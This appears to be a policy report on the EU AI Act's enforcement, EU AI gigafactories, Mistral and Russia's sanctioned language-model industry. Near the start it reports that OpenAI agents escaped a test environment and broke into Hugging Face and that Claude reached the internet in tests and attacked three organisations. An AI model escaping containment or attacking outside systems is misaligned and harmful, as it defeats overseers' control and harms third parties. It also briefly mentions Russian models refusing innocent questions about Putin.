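The AI Office also has few staff for the job and must compete with rich companies for experts. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and on specialised AI safety firms. The *Regulation* directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff but does not set a number.

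The AI Act's first hard case came from two accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

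In early September Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. She did not name the recipients, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes them as selected developers of the most advanced models. By mid-October it was known that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

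The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing them against both OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

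Both companies have a legal defence. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Lawyers argued in October that this exemption puts the two incidents out of the Commission's reach, because both happened during tests. Stanciuc's report gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

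The Act's wording partly supports each side, and no court has ruled on the dispute. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything inside a laboratory were exempt. But these duties apply to providers of models on the market, and an unreleased model is not on the market. The Commission's position would be strongest if an agent ran on a model that Europeans could already use, because the exemption covers only the period before release.

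If the companies win the argument, the Act will have little hold over new models before they are sold, when they may be most dangerous. Laboratories use their strongest models internally before selling them, and an agent that escapes from a server in California can reach a hospital in Ghent even if its maker has not put it on the European market.

### Military and national-security uses

Article 2 of the Act, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that companies sell or states use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. It exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

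A firm that builds targeting software only for armed forces therefore has no duties under the Act, however dangerous the software is. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must comply because of the civilian use. The army's own use is still exempt, since the preamble puts the military use of a civilian system outside the Act, "with or without modification" (quoted on the website of DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy). The exclusion mentions only AI systems, not the models they are built on, so Mistral would keep its duties for a general-purpose model on the open market even if the French army were its largest customer.

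The AI Act lists law enforcement among its high-risk uses, but a government could try to avoid the rules by describing a border surveillance system as a matter of national security, which the Act exempts.

The AI Act, the EU's strictest technology law, thus has almost no effect on military uses of AI, which matter most between armed states. It does not stop a member state from buying an autonomous weapon, and it gives the Commission no say over how an American company serves the Pentagon. Any limits on such weapons would have to come from national law or international talks. The Act has also caused little of the delay at European defence firms.

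### Testing the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the world through its market alone. In her account, it works when the market is too big to abandon, the regulator is capable and strict, and the customers cannot move elsewhere. Companies must also find it impractical to make one version of a product for Europe and another for everyone else. They then follow the EU rule everywhere, and some governments later copy it. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law of 2018. According to the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinational firms found it easier to apply GDPR-style standards to all their operations than to run several systems.

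Watermarking is the clearest example so far of the AI Act's hold over foreign AI companies. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. When several words fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a language model often chooses between them using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage fits the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced the method in August and gave compliance with the Act as the reason. The company applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to "scope it by region". By December, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covered models from before August and still applied wherever Anthropic offers Claude.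 Information Age expected OpenAI to mark its text worldwide too.

A student in Ohio now gets watermarked text because of a law made in Brussels. As in the June shutdown, one government's rule spread because a company could not tell which users or text it covered. That can change, and Anthropic says it will keep looking at other approaches. Watermarking is also cheap and barely noticeable, which makes the requirement easy to extend beyond the EU.

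When companies can easily separate European users from others, they have often complied with EU rules only in Europe. In 2024, X agreed to stop training its chatbot Grok on certain posts by EU users, but did not make the same promise to Americans. Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU that year, but not in the United States. Both acted under other EU laws, but companies could meet many of the AI Act's requirements in the same way.

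Other companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, and Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a model that handles images because European rules were too unpredictable. Those decisions mostly concerned privacy law. Bertuzzi expects the AI Act to delay some of the most advanced models by a few weeks. Fable 5, however, seems to have reached Europe promptly, since European users were among those who lost access to it three days after its launch.

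The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, Hajdari reports. Of those, 53%, or about 205 companies, cited the AI Act in their public disclosures. Some 47% of the companies citing the Act have headquarters outside the EU, which is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the whole sample. Many of these presumably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway. Companies can also cite the Act without following it, and only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions.

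Governments have been slower than companies to follow the EU. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that Peru had adopted laws on the EU's pattern and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea is a partial exception. Its law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. This suggests that the Brussels effect is real but narrow, and strongest for technical features that companies would rather build once for all markets.

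### American pressure

Enforcement also depends on how much economic retaliation the EU is willing to risk. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, and Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in return. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office had already named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept pursuing American technology firms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

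It is hard to show that this pressure has weakened the AI Act so far. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, but European industry also disliked those rules, and legislators kept the model rules that affect American laboratories most. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the model rules, and the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first real test. The Commission's position may be a little easier than in the Google case, because the US government has also been demanding a say in the same companies' releases.

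### The effect on European firms

Critics in Europe commonly complain that the Act holds back the companies Europe needs to become less dependent on foreign AI companies. Small firms have fewer people to handle the paperwork, and money they spend on lawyers can't be spent on engineers. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU admitted that the burden was heavier than expected and extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

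There is also evidence from the GDPR. The economist Joel Waldfogel and three co-authors found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after that law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Small app developers are very different from frontier laboratories, but many European companies that build on other people's models are also small.

The Act is nonetheless a poor explanation for Europe's present weakness in AI models. The high-risk rules, the most burdensome part of the law, have not yet applied to any company, although uncertainty about them may have put off some investors. The systemic-risk duties apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and only to models above a threshold that few European developers reach. Europe was already far behind in private investment and compute when the model rules began to apply in August 2025. The rules have not stopped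 Europeans from using AI either, since a larger share of people use it in France than in the United States.

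## Europe's AI gigafactories, researchers and model companies

The EU has about 5% of the world's AI compute. Its main plan for getting more is to help private companies build up to seven very large data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. It invited bids on 30 July 2026 and set a deadline of 12 November, but has since moved it several times. As of early December, the EU has not selected any winners.

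### From AI Factories to gigafactories

The EU already runs a network of public supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI Factories", which give start-ups and small firms free support, and 13 linked sites called antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

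The largest of these machines is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists it among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. A French machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The ranking overstates Europe's position in AI, because it tests scientific calculation and AI companies rarely enter their own machines. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, while xAI had roughly 27 times as many at the end of 2025.

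A gigafactory has to be much bigger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set a minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents for a moderate-sized gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one. Companies may spread a project over several sites or countries, as long as one site reaches the minimum size. The call has two parts, or lots, and each project grows in two phases. The funding figures below come from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026).

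| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Compute in phase one | at least JUPITER's level | up to twice JUPITER's level |
| Compute in phase two | at least 75,000 H100-equivalents | at least 100,000 H100-equivalents |

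Early interest was strong. The European Commission reports that it received 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states when it informally asked for ideas in 2025. These proposals required little of the proposers, however, and firm bids have been slower to arrive. On 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no offers and was extending the deadline to 3 December. The lack of offers at that stage is weak evidence of failure, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment.

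The organisers then gave the two lots separate deadlines. They moved the deadline for Lot 1 to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November they moved the deadline for Lot 2 to 30 December to give bidders longer to prepare. The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027 and for construction to begin that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). That leaves very little time to judge the bids for Lot 1.

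One likely bidder is a Spanish consortium that includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Lockwood also lists a joint Finnish, Estonian and Latvian project, led by Nokia and located next to an existing supercomputer in Kajaani, and a Romanian project with no clear industrial leader. In Germany, the builder Hochtief was preparing a bid, but the telecoms company Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos have pulled out of its consortium, according to the Handelsblatt story in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* (2026).

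### Who pays and who gets the computing time

The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but the companies must find the money to build it. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), EU law also allowed direct contributions to construction, but the organisers chose the purchase model. Under this model, investors know that the operator will have at least one reliable customer.

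The EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. EuroHPC JU told governments before the call that this cost includes chips, memory, storage, networks, cooling and software, but not the building or the site's general utilities. The host country must at least match the EU's contribution. If a Lot 1 project needed €3 billion of computing infrastructure, the cap would allow the EU to spend €510 million, slightly more than the €500 million it offers per project. With the host country's share, public buyers would commit about €1 billion. The companies would have to earn back the other €2 billion, and the cost of the building, from other customers.

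The programme's headline figures seem to come from the same arithmetic. Four projects at €500 million each and three at €1 billion each add up to €5 billion from the EU, or €10 billion once member states match it. That €5 billion is 17% of about €29 billion, which is close to the €30 billion total the Commission expects.

Most of this money is not yet secure. The EU has committed only the €1 billion for phase one. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028 and has not yet been agreed by governments. The private €20 billion is a forecast, and Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* calls the €30 billion a "mobilisation estimate".

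In return for their money, the EU and the participating states receive part of the computing capacity for five years. Each government decides how to distribute its own share, which is intended for researchers, public authorities and companies, especially small ones. The operator sells the remaining capacity commercially to customers anywhere in the world. Eighteen member states had signed up by the end of July, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but the Netherlands had not. States that pay but do not win a gigafactory can still buy time on a gigafactory elsewhere.

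### The programme beside American spending

If companies build all seven gigafactories at their minimum size, the EU will gain 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what it has now. This addition is slightly less than xAI had at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's stock in May 2026. The winners have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating, so even the first phase may not be running until the second half of 2028. By then, 600,000 units will be a much smaller share of the world's stock.

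The gap in spending is similar. The whole EU programme, spread over several years, equals about one month of the combined 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, and its public part equals about ten days. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) converts the €10 billion of public funding to $11.5 billion. At that rate, the whole programme is worth about $34.5 billion. In their 2025 results, Amazon reported capital spending of about $131 billion, Microsoft $118 billion, Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion, for a total of about $412 billion. All four planned to spend more in 2026, and Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion.

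This comparison is a little unfair to Europe because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and all four companies spend some of the money on data centres in Europe. The gigafactories are also a small part of what companies plan to build there. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 600,000 would need about 840 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, so the gigafactories would need at most 4% of the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for all European data centres by 2031.

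The gigafactories' value therefore depends more on who controls their compute than on how much they add. If American companies own or rent most of the other 96%, a few sites that answer to European governments could matter in a crisis, when a ministry or hospital network needs capacity that no foreign order can cut off. But 600,000 units spread over seven operators would not let Europe keep up with the largest American laboratories in training frontier models.

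### Customers, chips and control

Critics doubt that Europe has enough customers for machines of this size. In October 2025 the think tank interface argued in a policy brief that the Commission was treating a shortage of compute as the main reason for Europe's weakness in AI, when demand would decide whether the billions invested achieved anything. In the United States, data centres of this size usually have one or a few customers with enormous needs, such as frontier laboratories, of which Europe has almost none.

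The Commission replies, in part, that supply has to come first. Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. The public purchases are meant to cover the early years, and bidders must show letters of intent or contracts from other customers.

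Deutsche Telekom, one of the few European companies that could build a gigafactory, does not think the public purchases are large enough. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company had expected governments to guarantee 30–35% of a site's use. Because that share applies only to the computing part, he put the real figure at 10–15% at most. He also said that operators must keep 60% of capacity available for the public sector, which would leave expensive machines idle. *Ausverkauft* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that his investors could not finance this at present. Höttges is bargaining for better terms, which is a reason for some caution about his numbers. But if a company with Telekom's customers and credit hesitates, weaker bidders probably will too.

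Telekom's own experience also shows that Europeans will pay for compute. Its AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and was sold out by November, with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. Telekom is now doubling the number of chips. After the expansion the site will still use only 20 megawatts, while a gigafactory of the minimum size would need about 100 if it used H100s. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's business services, said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the real work was finding customers. The Munich sales suggest there is demand for sites that expand as customers sign up, but they are much weaker evidence of demand for a site that must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents on a timetable set in Brussels.

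American companies are the obvious customers for the spare capacity. Open Future cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. The tender rules allow such companies to be major customers of a gigafactory, particularly in its first phase, but a bidder that relies on a few large customers must have a time-limited plan to find more European ones. Renting to the American companies may be the only way to fill the buildings quickly, but part of a programme meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies would then rely on income from them.

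The chips will be American too, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the call opened. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winners get hardware. It has since asked for more powerful chips, which pushes bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In the longer term, it hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will help European firms design processors and eventually manufacture them. The rules encourage bidders to add European hardware gradually but do not require it.

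Relying on American chips is less risky than relying on American models, at least in the short run. The June order cut users off from Claude within hours, but a chip already installed in Catalonia keeps working whatever Washington decides. Still, the gigafactories will need new chips regularly. EuroHPC estimates that this kind of hardware pays for itself over five years, and by then it will be far behind the newest chips. A letter of intent from Nvidia would be of little use if the US government refused an export licence. The EU would have some years to respond to a refusal, rather than hours, and it could threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return.

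The third complaint concerns private control, because the companies that build the gigafactories will decide who gets most of the computing time and at what price. The Commission has tried to limit this risk through conditions on ownership and operation. A company under European control must lead each consortium. The infrastructure and data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts and export restrictions, and the operator may not subcontract core technical work to non-EU firms. By the fourth year, each gigafactory should also have European software, including the cloud and AI layers.

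These rules are stricter than those for an ordinary data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin, but they have a large exception. Big foreign customers can keep control over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, and the sovereignty conditions may not apply to those services. Suppose Microsoft rents a third of a gigafactory and offers American models there. An order like the one in June would again cut European users off from those models. The European operator would still have the chips and could run other models on them if its contract with Microsoft allowed it. Foreign companies can also join the consortia. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) names the United States, Britain, Japan and India among the eligible countries and describes the aim as attracting capital.

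### Research and talent

Europe is better supplied with the expertise needed to use compute than with compute itself. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, European papers received about 21% of the world's citations of AI papers in 2023, behind China but well ahead of the United States, at 13%.

The same index attributed 50 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2023 to the United States and 34 to China, which left few for Europe. Europe's universities publish a lot of solid work, but the papers that change the field come mostly from places with more compute and money. Citations are also an increasingly poor guide to research strength, because the leading laboratories no longer publish much about how they build their best models.

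Figures on where researchers work are older. The American think tank MacroPolo studied people with papers at the 2022 edition of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Among those it rated as top-tier, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The remaining 30% were spread across Europe, Canada, India and all other countries. China had awarded 47% of the group's first degrees, and the United States 18%. American institutions gained their lead largely by attracting people educated in other countries, and Europe could in principle do the same.

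The gap is widest in finished models, where the United States produces far more than any European country. Europe's low private investment fits this pattern much better than a shortage of good scientists does, since European research papers are strong. A doctoral student in Munich or Paris can write an excellent paper with a few dozen chips, but training a frontier model takes thousands, and most employers with that many are American.

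In November 2025 the Commission began a €107 million pilot of the EU's newest research scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). RAISE is meant to give scientists in different countries shared access to compute, data and training, without building a single new institute. Part of the money pays for research networks and doctoral programmes intended to attract and keep AI experts. The Commission also set aside €600 million to improve scientists' access to computing power, including reserved time on the gigafactories.

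The pilot's budget is about a tenth of the €1 billion that the first stage of Telekom's Munich site cost. The pilot may achieve its main purpose of helping chemists and climate scientists use AI, but it can do little to match the salaries at American laboratories. Scientists will also have to wait for the gigafactories to open before they can use the time reserved for them, and until then they will have to share the existing public supercomputers.

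### Mistral

Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer of large language models. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded it in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. All three trained at the European laboratories of American companies they now compete with, although such laboratories are often blamed for draining Europe's talent.

Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, has raised far more money than most European start-ups. In September 2025 investors put in €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, Europe's strongest company in the chip supply chain, contributed €1.3 billion of this and became the largest shareholder. Earlier investors included Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed. Anthropic's valuation in mid-2026 was about 70 times Mistral's September 2025 valuation. Mistral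 may have become more valuable in the roughly nine months between, but not by enough to change the comparison much.

Mistral's models have been good but have not reached the frontier. The company released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and published its weights. On LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, the model ranked sixth among open-weight models and second among those that answer without first reasoning at length. Closed models from American laboratories ranked higher. These rankings are a year old, so they don't show how large the gap is today.

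Mistral trained this model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. JUPITER has eight times as much compute, and the smallest gigafactory would have 25 times as much. A bigger machine might help Mistral a lot, but Mistral would have to pay for time on it. If an hour on one H100-equivalent costs $2, using 75,000 of them for three months would cost about $324 million. That is about a sixth of what Mistral raised in September 2025, for a single training run that might fail. American laboratories can afford several such runs a year, as well as the many smaller experiments that precede them.

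Mistral is securing its own data centres rather than waiting for the EU to build them. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as powerful as an H100, so the site would have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, more than JUPITER. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres. Mistral, Nvidia, the French public bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX are partners in a much larger campus near Paris, with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts.

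All these sites depend on Nvidia, and the largest also depends on Gulf money. Mistral's open-weight models would still protect a French ministry from a shutdown like the one in June, because neither Mistral nor the US government can switch them off. The US government could stop new chips from reaching Mistral, which would slow its next models but leave the existing ones working.

The ministry would get the same protection from a Chinese open-weight model, which might also perform better. Mistral's advantage is that it is subject to French law and can send engineers to adapt the software. These matter a lot to a bank or a government office with confidential files, but less to a small company that wants good answers at the lowest price. Mistral needs many such small customers to pay for larger training runs without more foreign capital.

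## Russia's language models under sanctions

Russian companies have had no legal access to the best AI chips since 2022, while Mistral can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, at least for now. Few Russian companies still train large models from scratch. Most download an open-weight Chinese model, usually Alibaba's Qwen, and adapt it to Russian.

### The companies and their models

*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) names Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS as the leading developers. Sber is the state-controlled savings bank and MTS is a mobile operator. Yandex, best known for its search engine, was Russia's largest private technology company until investors approved by the government bought it.

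| Company | Model | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | GigaChat | Random numbers, with a design modelled on China's DeepSeek |
| Yandex | YandexGPT 5 Pro | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Yandex | Alice AI LLM | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Bank | T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B |
| MTS | Cotype | Successive versions of Qwen |

GigaChat is the largest of these. Sber says *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the July 2026 version, has 432 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them for any one piece of text. Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Experts estimate the cost of developing Sber's largest model at 4–6 billion roubles, roughly $50–70 million, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026).

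Yandex concentrates on everyday work with texts and documents. It says its cheap model, Alice AI LLM Flash, beat GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in 56% of comparisons on business tasks (www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026)). The margin is narrow, and the tests were Yandex's own. T-pro 2.0 has only 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

### Starting from another model's weights

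A new model begins as random numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the next token badly. This stage takes most of the computing power. A developer who loads Qwen's published weights skips this stage and starts with a model that already handles grammar, arithmetic and programming.

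Yandex confirms in documentation quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) that Alice AI LLM started from Qwen3-235B. It says a full training cycle takes "an order of magnitude less time" this way than when starting from random weights.

*T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how T-Bank adapted Alibaba's Qwen model to Russian. The bank's engineers replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. This cut the average word in Russian and seven other Cyrillic-script languages from 3.6 tokens to 2.7, which makes answers faster and cheaper. They then trained the model on 40 billion more tokens, about half of them Russian. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 900 times as many, or 36 trillion according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. Part of the new training material also came from a Chinese model, because a larger Qwen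 model wrote the answers that T-pro learned from.

T-Bank's adapted version of an Alibaba model scored 0.66 on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, compared with 0.58 for the original. On problems from Russian mathematics olympiads, the adapted model scored 54% and the original 53%. T-Bank had improved the model's Russian, but nearly all of its mathematical ability came from Alibaba.

bne IntelliNews reports that the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat build on Qwen. The companies' own documents confirm this for Yandex and T-Bank, but the evidence is weaker for BerryLM, a model from the online retailer Wildberries. There is at least one small exception, since T-Bank's paper describes YandexGPT-5-Lite as fully trained by Yandex.

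GigaChat relies on Chinese work in a different way. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that an earlier version, GigaChat MAX, is based on DeepSeek's code. Code and design determine how a model calculates but contain nothing it has learned, so Sber still had to pay for the long first stage of training.

That choice made more sense when Chinese models were bad at Russian. The blog post announcing GigaChat MAX called Qwen nearly unusable in the language. But by the end of 2025, Qwen3-32B scored 84 on T-Bank's test of difficult Russian requests, while Sber's GigaChat 2 Max scored 61. T-Bank competes with Sber, so its test may not be neutral, but the difference is large.

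Many customers use Chinese models directly, without a Russian adaptation. On Yandex's cloud platform for businesses, Yandex's own models handled 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, while Qwen and DeepSeek together handled 35% (Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026)). MTS's cloud customers used 11 times as many tokens from Chinese models in those six months as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026).

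Some Russians pay middlemen for access to foreign models. One Russian company estimated that about 50 unofficial resellers were operating by August, with monthly sales of 100–150 million roubles, compared with 700 million for legal suppliers (The Moscow Times, *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок*, 2026). In December, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models (Meduza, *Ethics abroad, control at home*, 2026).

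### How far behind Russia is

The best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LMArena, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. Stanford University's index of national AI strength placed Russia 28th of 36 countries.

Russia's position does not seem to have improved since. Clark (2025) noted in *Import AI 417* that GigaChat 2 Max was sixth on the Russian-language ranking MERA in June 2025. In October 2026, Kuteynikov and Popovets found Russian models well outside the top ten on both MERA and LLM Arena, another Russian-language ranking.

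Estimates of how far Russia lags differ widely. Dmitry Solntsev, who heads Sber's Siberian division, said in October that GigaChat was about a month behind the latest DeepSeek (WEK's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026)). Sokolov reported in January, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, that a centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors AI for the government put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China.

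Sber's published scores suggest something in between. In July it compared its finished chat model with DeepSeek V3.2, which was then about seven months old. GigaChat averaged 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0, though GigaChat did much worse on command-line tasks, scoring 13 against 29. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so GigaChat was probably more than a year behind the frontier. GigaChat 4 may have narrowed the gap.

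### Chips, money, electricity and people

The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and South Korea, Taiwan and Japan soon did the same. By 2024 Russia's recorded imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% below their pre-war level, the Wall Street Journal found in UN trade data. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of what was left, up from 22% in 2021.

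These figures miss some of the chips that arrive through third countries. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers advertised a machine with room for 20 of Nvidia's banned H200 chips, so smuggling had not stopped. But smuggling has become much harder. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Sber said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips for GigaChat, but Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first.

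Russian chips will not fill the gap soon. The designer Baikal expects to launch its first AI chips around 2029–2030, and bne IntelliNews reports that they already lag behind Nvidia's current products. Russian manufacturers hope to master production at 28 nanometres, a rough label for component size, by 2030. Manufacturers elsewhere reached that level in 2011.

Russian companies also have far less money to spend than their American rivals. Their combined budget for AI hardware is $1.5–2.5 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected capital spending of $635–665 billion in 2026, which is about that much every day. Even so, $2 billion could buy about 50,000 H100s at ordinary prices, with twice the computing power of JUPITER, the largest European public machine. The embargo therefore probably limits Russian companies more than their budget does.

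Electricity supply would limit a large expansion of Russia's data centres. Together they have 1.2–1.7 gigawatts of capacity, while xAI's campus near Memphis alone runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Grid companies around Moscow, where most model developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres.

The war also drove away many of the people who could make good use of scarce chips. Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned, and the labour ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. Anna Fedosova, a founder who moved to Prague, guesses that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers have gone. The teams that build language models also lost people. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* cites a source who said that several important developers had left Yandex for jobs abroad, some at OpenAI.

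Russia's national AI strategy, revised in February 2024, sets a modest target of at least one exaflop of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but the number of chips needed to reach it depends on how precise each calculation is. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the low precision common in AI, so 1,000 of them would meet the target. At the high precision that scientists use, it would take about 15,000 running at their theoretical maximum. JUPITER already reaches an exaflop at that higher precision.

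### The commission and the law

Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in November 2025 that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems, and ordered the creation of a central headquarters to direct the industry. A presidential commission on AI followed in February 2026. The worry is partly about secrecy, and Igor Ashmanov, a technology entrepreneur close to the Kremlin, had warned Putin in December that officials were using Western models in their daily work and could leak state secrets.

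Russia's first AI law began in March 2026 as a draft that covered the whole field, including the rights of individuals. Lawyers and businesses criticised it so heavily that legislators replaced it in June with a narrower bill on large models and state support for them. Putin signed the bill on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September. The detailed rules on the law's two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, will apply from March 2027.

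The developer of a sovereign model must control it throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully. A national model may contain foreign components under open licences. Both must have a Russian developer and run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. GigaChat could plausibly qualify as sovereign, while Alice, T-pro and Cotype would presumably qualify only as national. The conditions cover who owns the data centre but apparently not who made the chips, so a sovereign model could run on smuggled Nvidia hardware.

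Both kinds must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The digital ministry is developing a test for this with the FSB, the domestic security service. Under the current proposal, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would then decide whether it passes. GigaChat and Alice already refuse even innocent questions about Putin, according to Meduza.

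A model that qualifies as sovereign or national may gain a protected market, because later rules could require organisations to use one. If they do, organisations that already use a different model can keep it until September 2032, according to Linux.org.ru's *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026).

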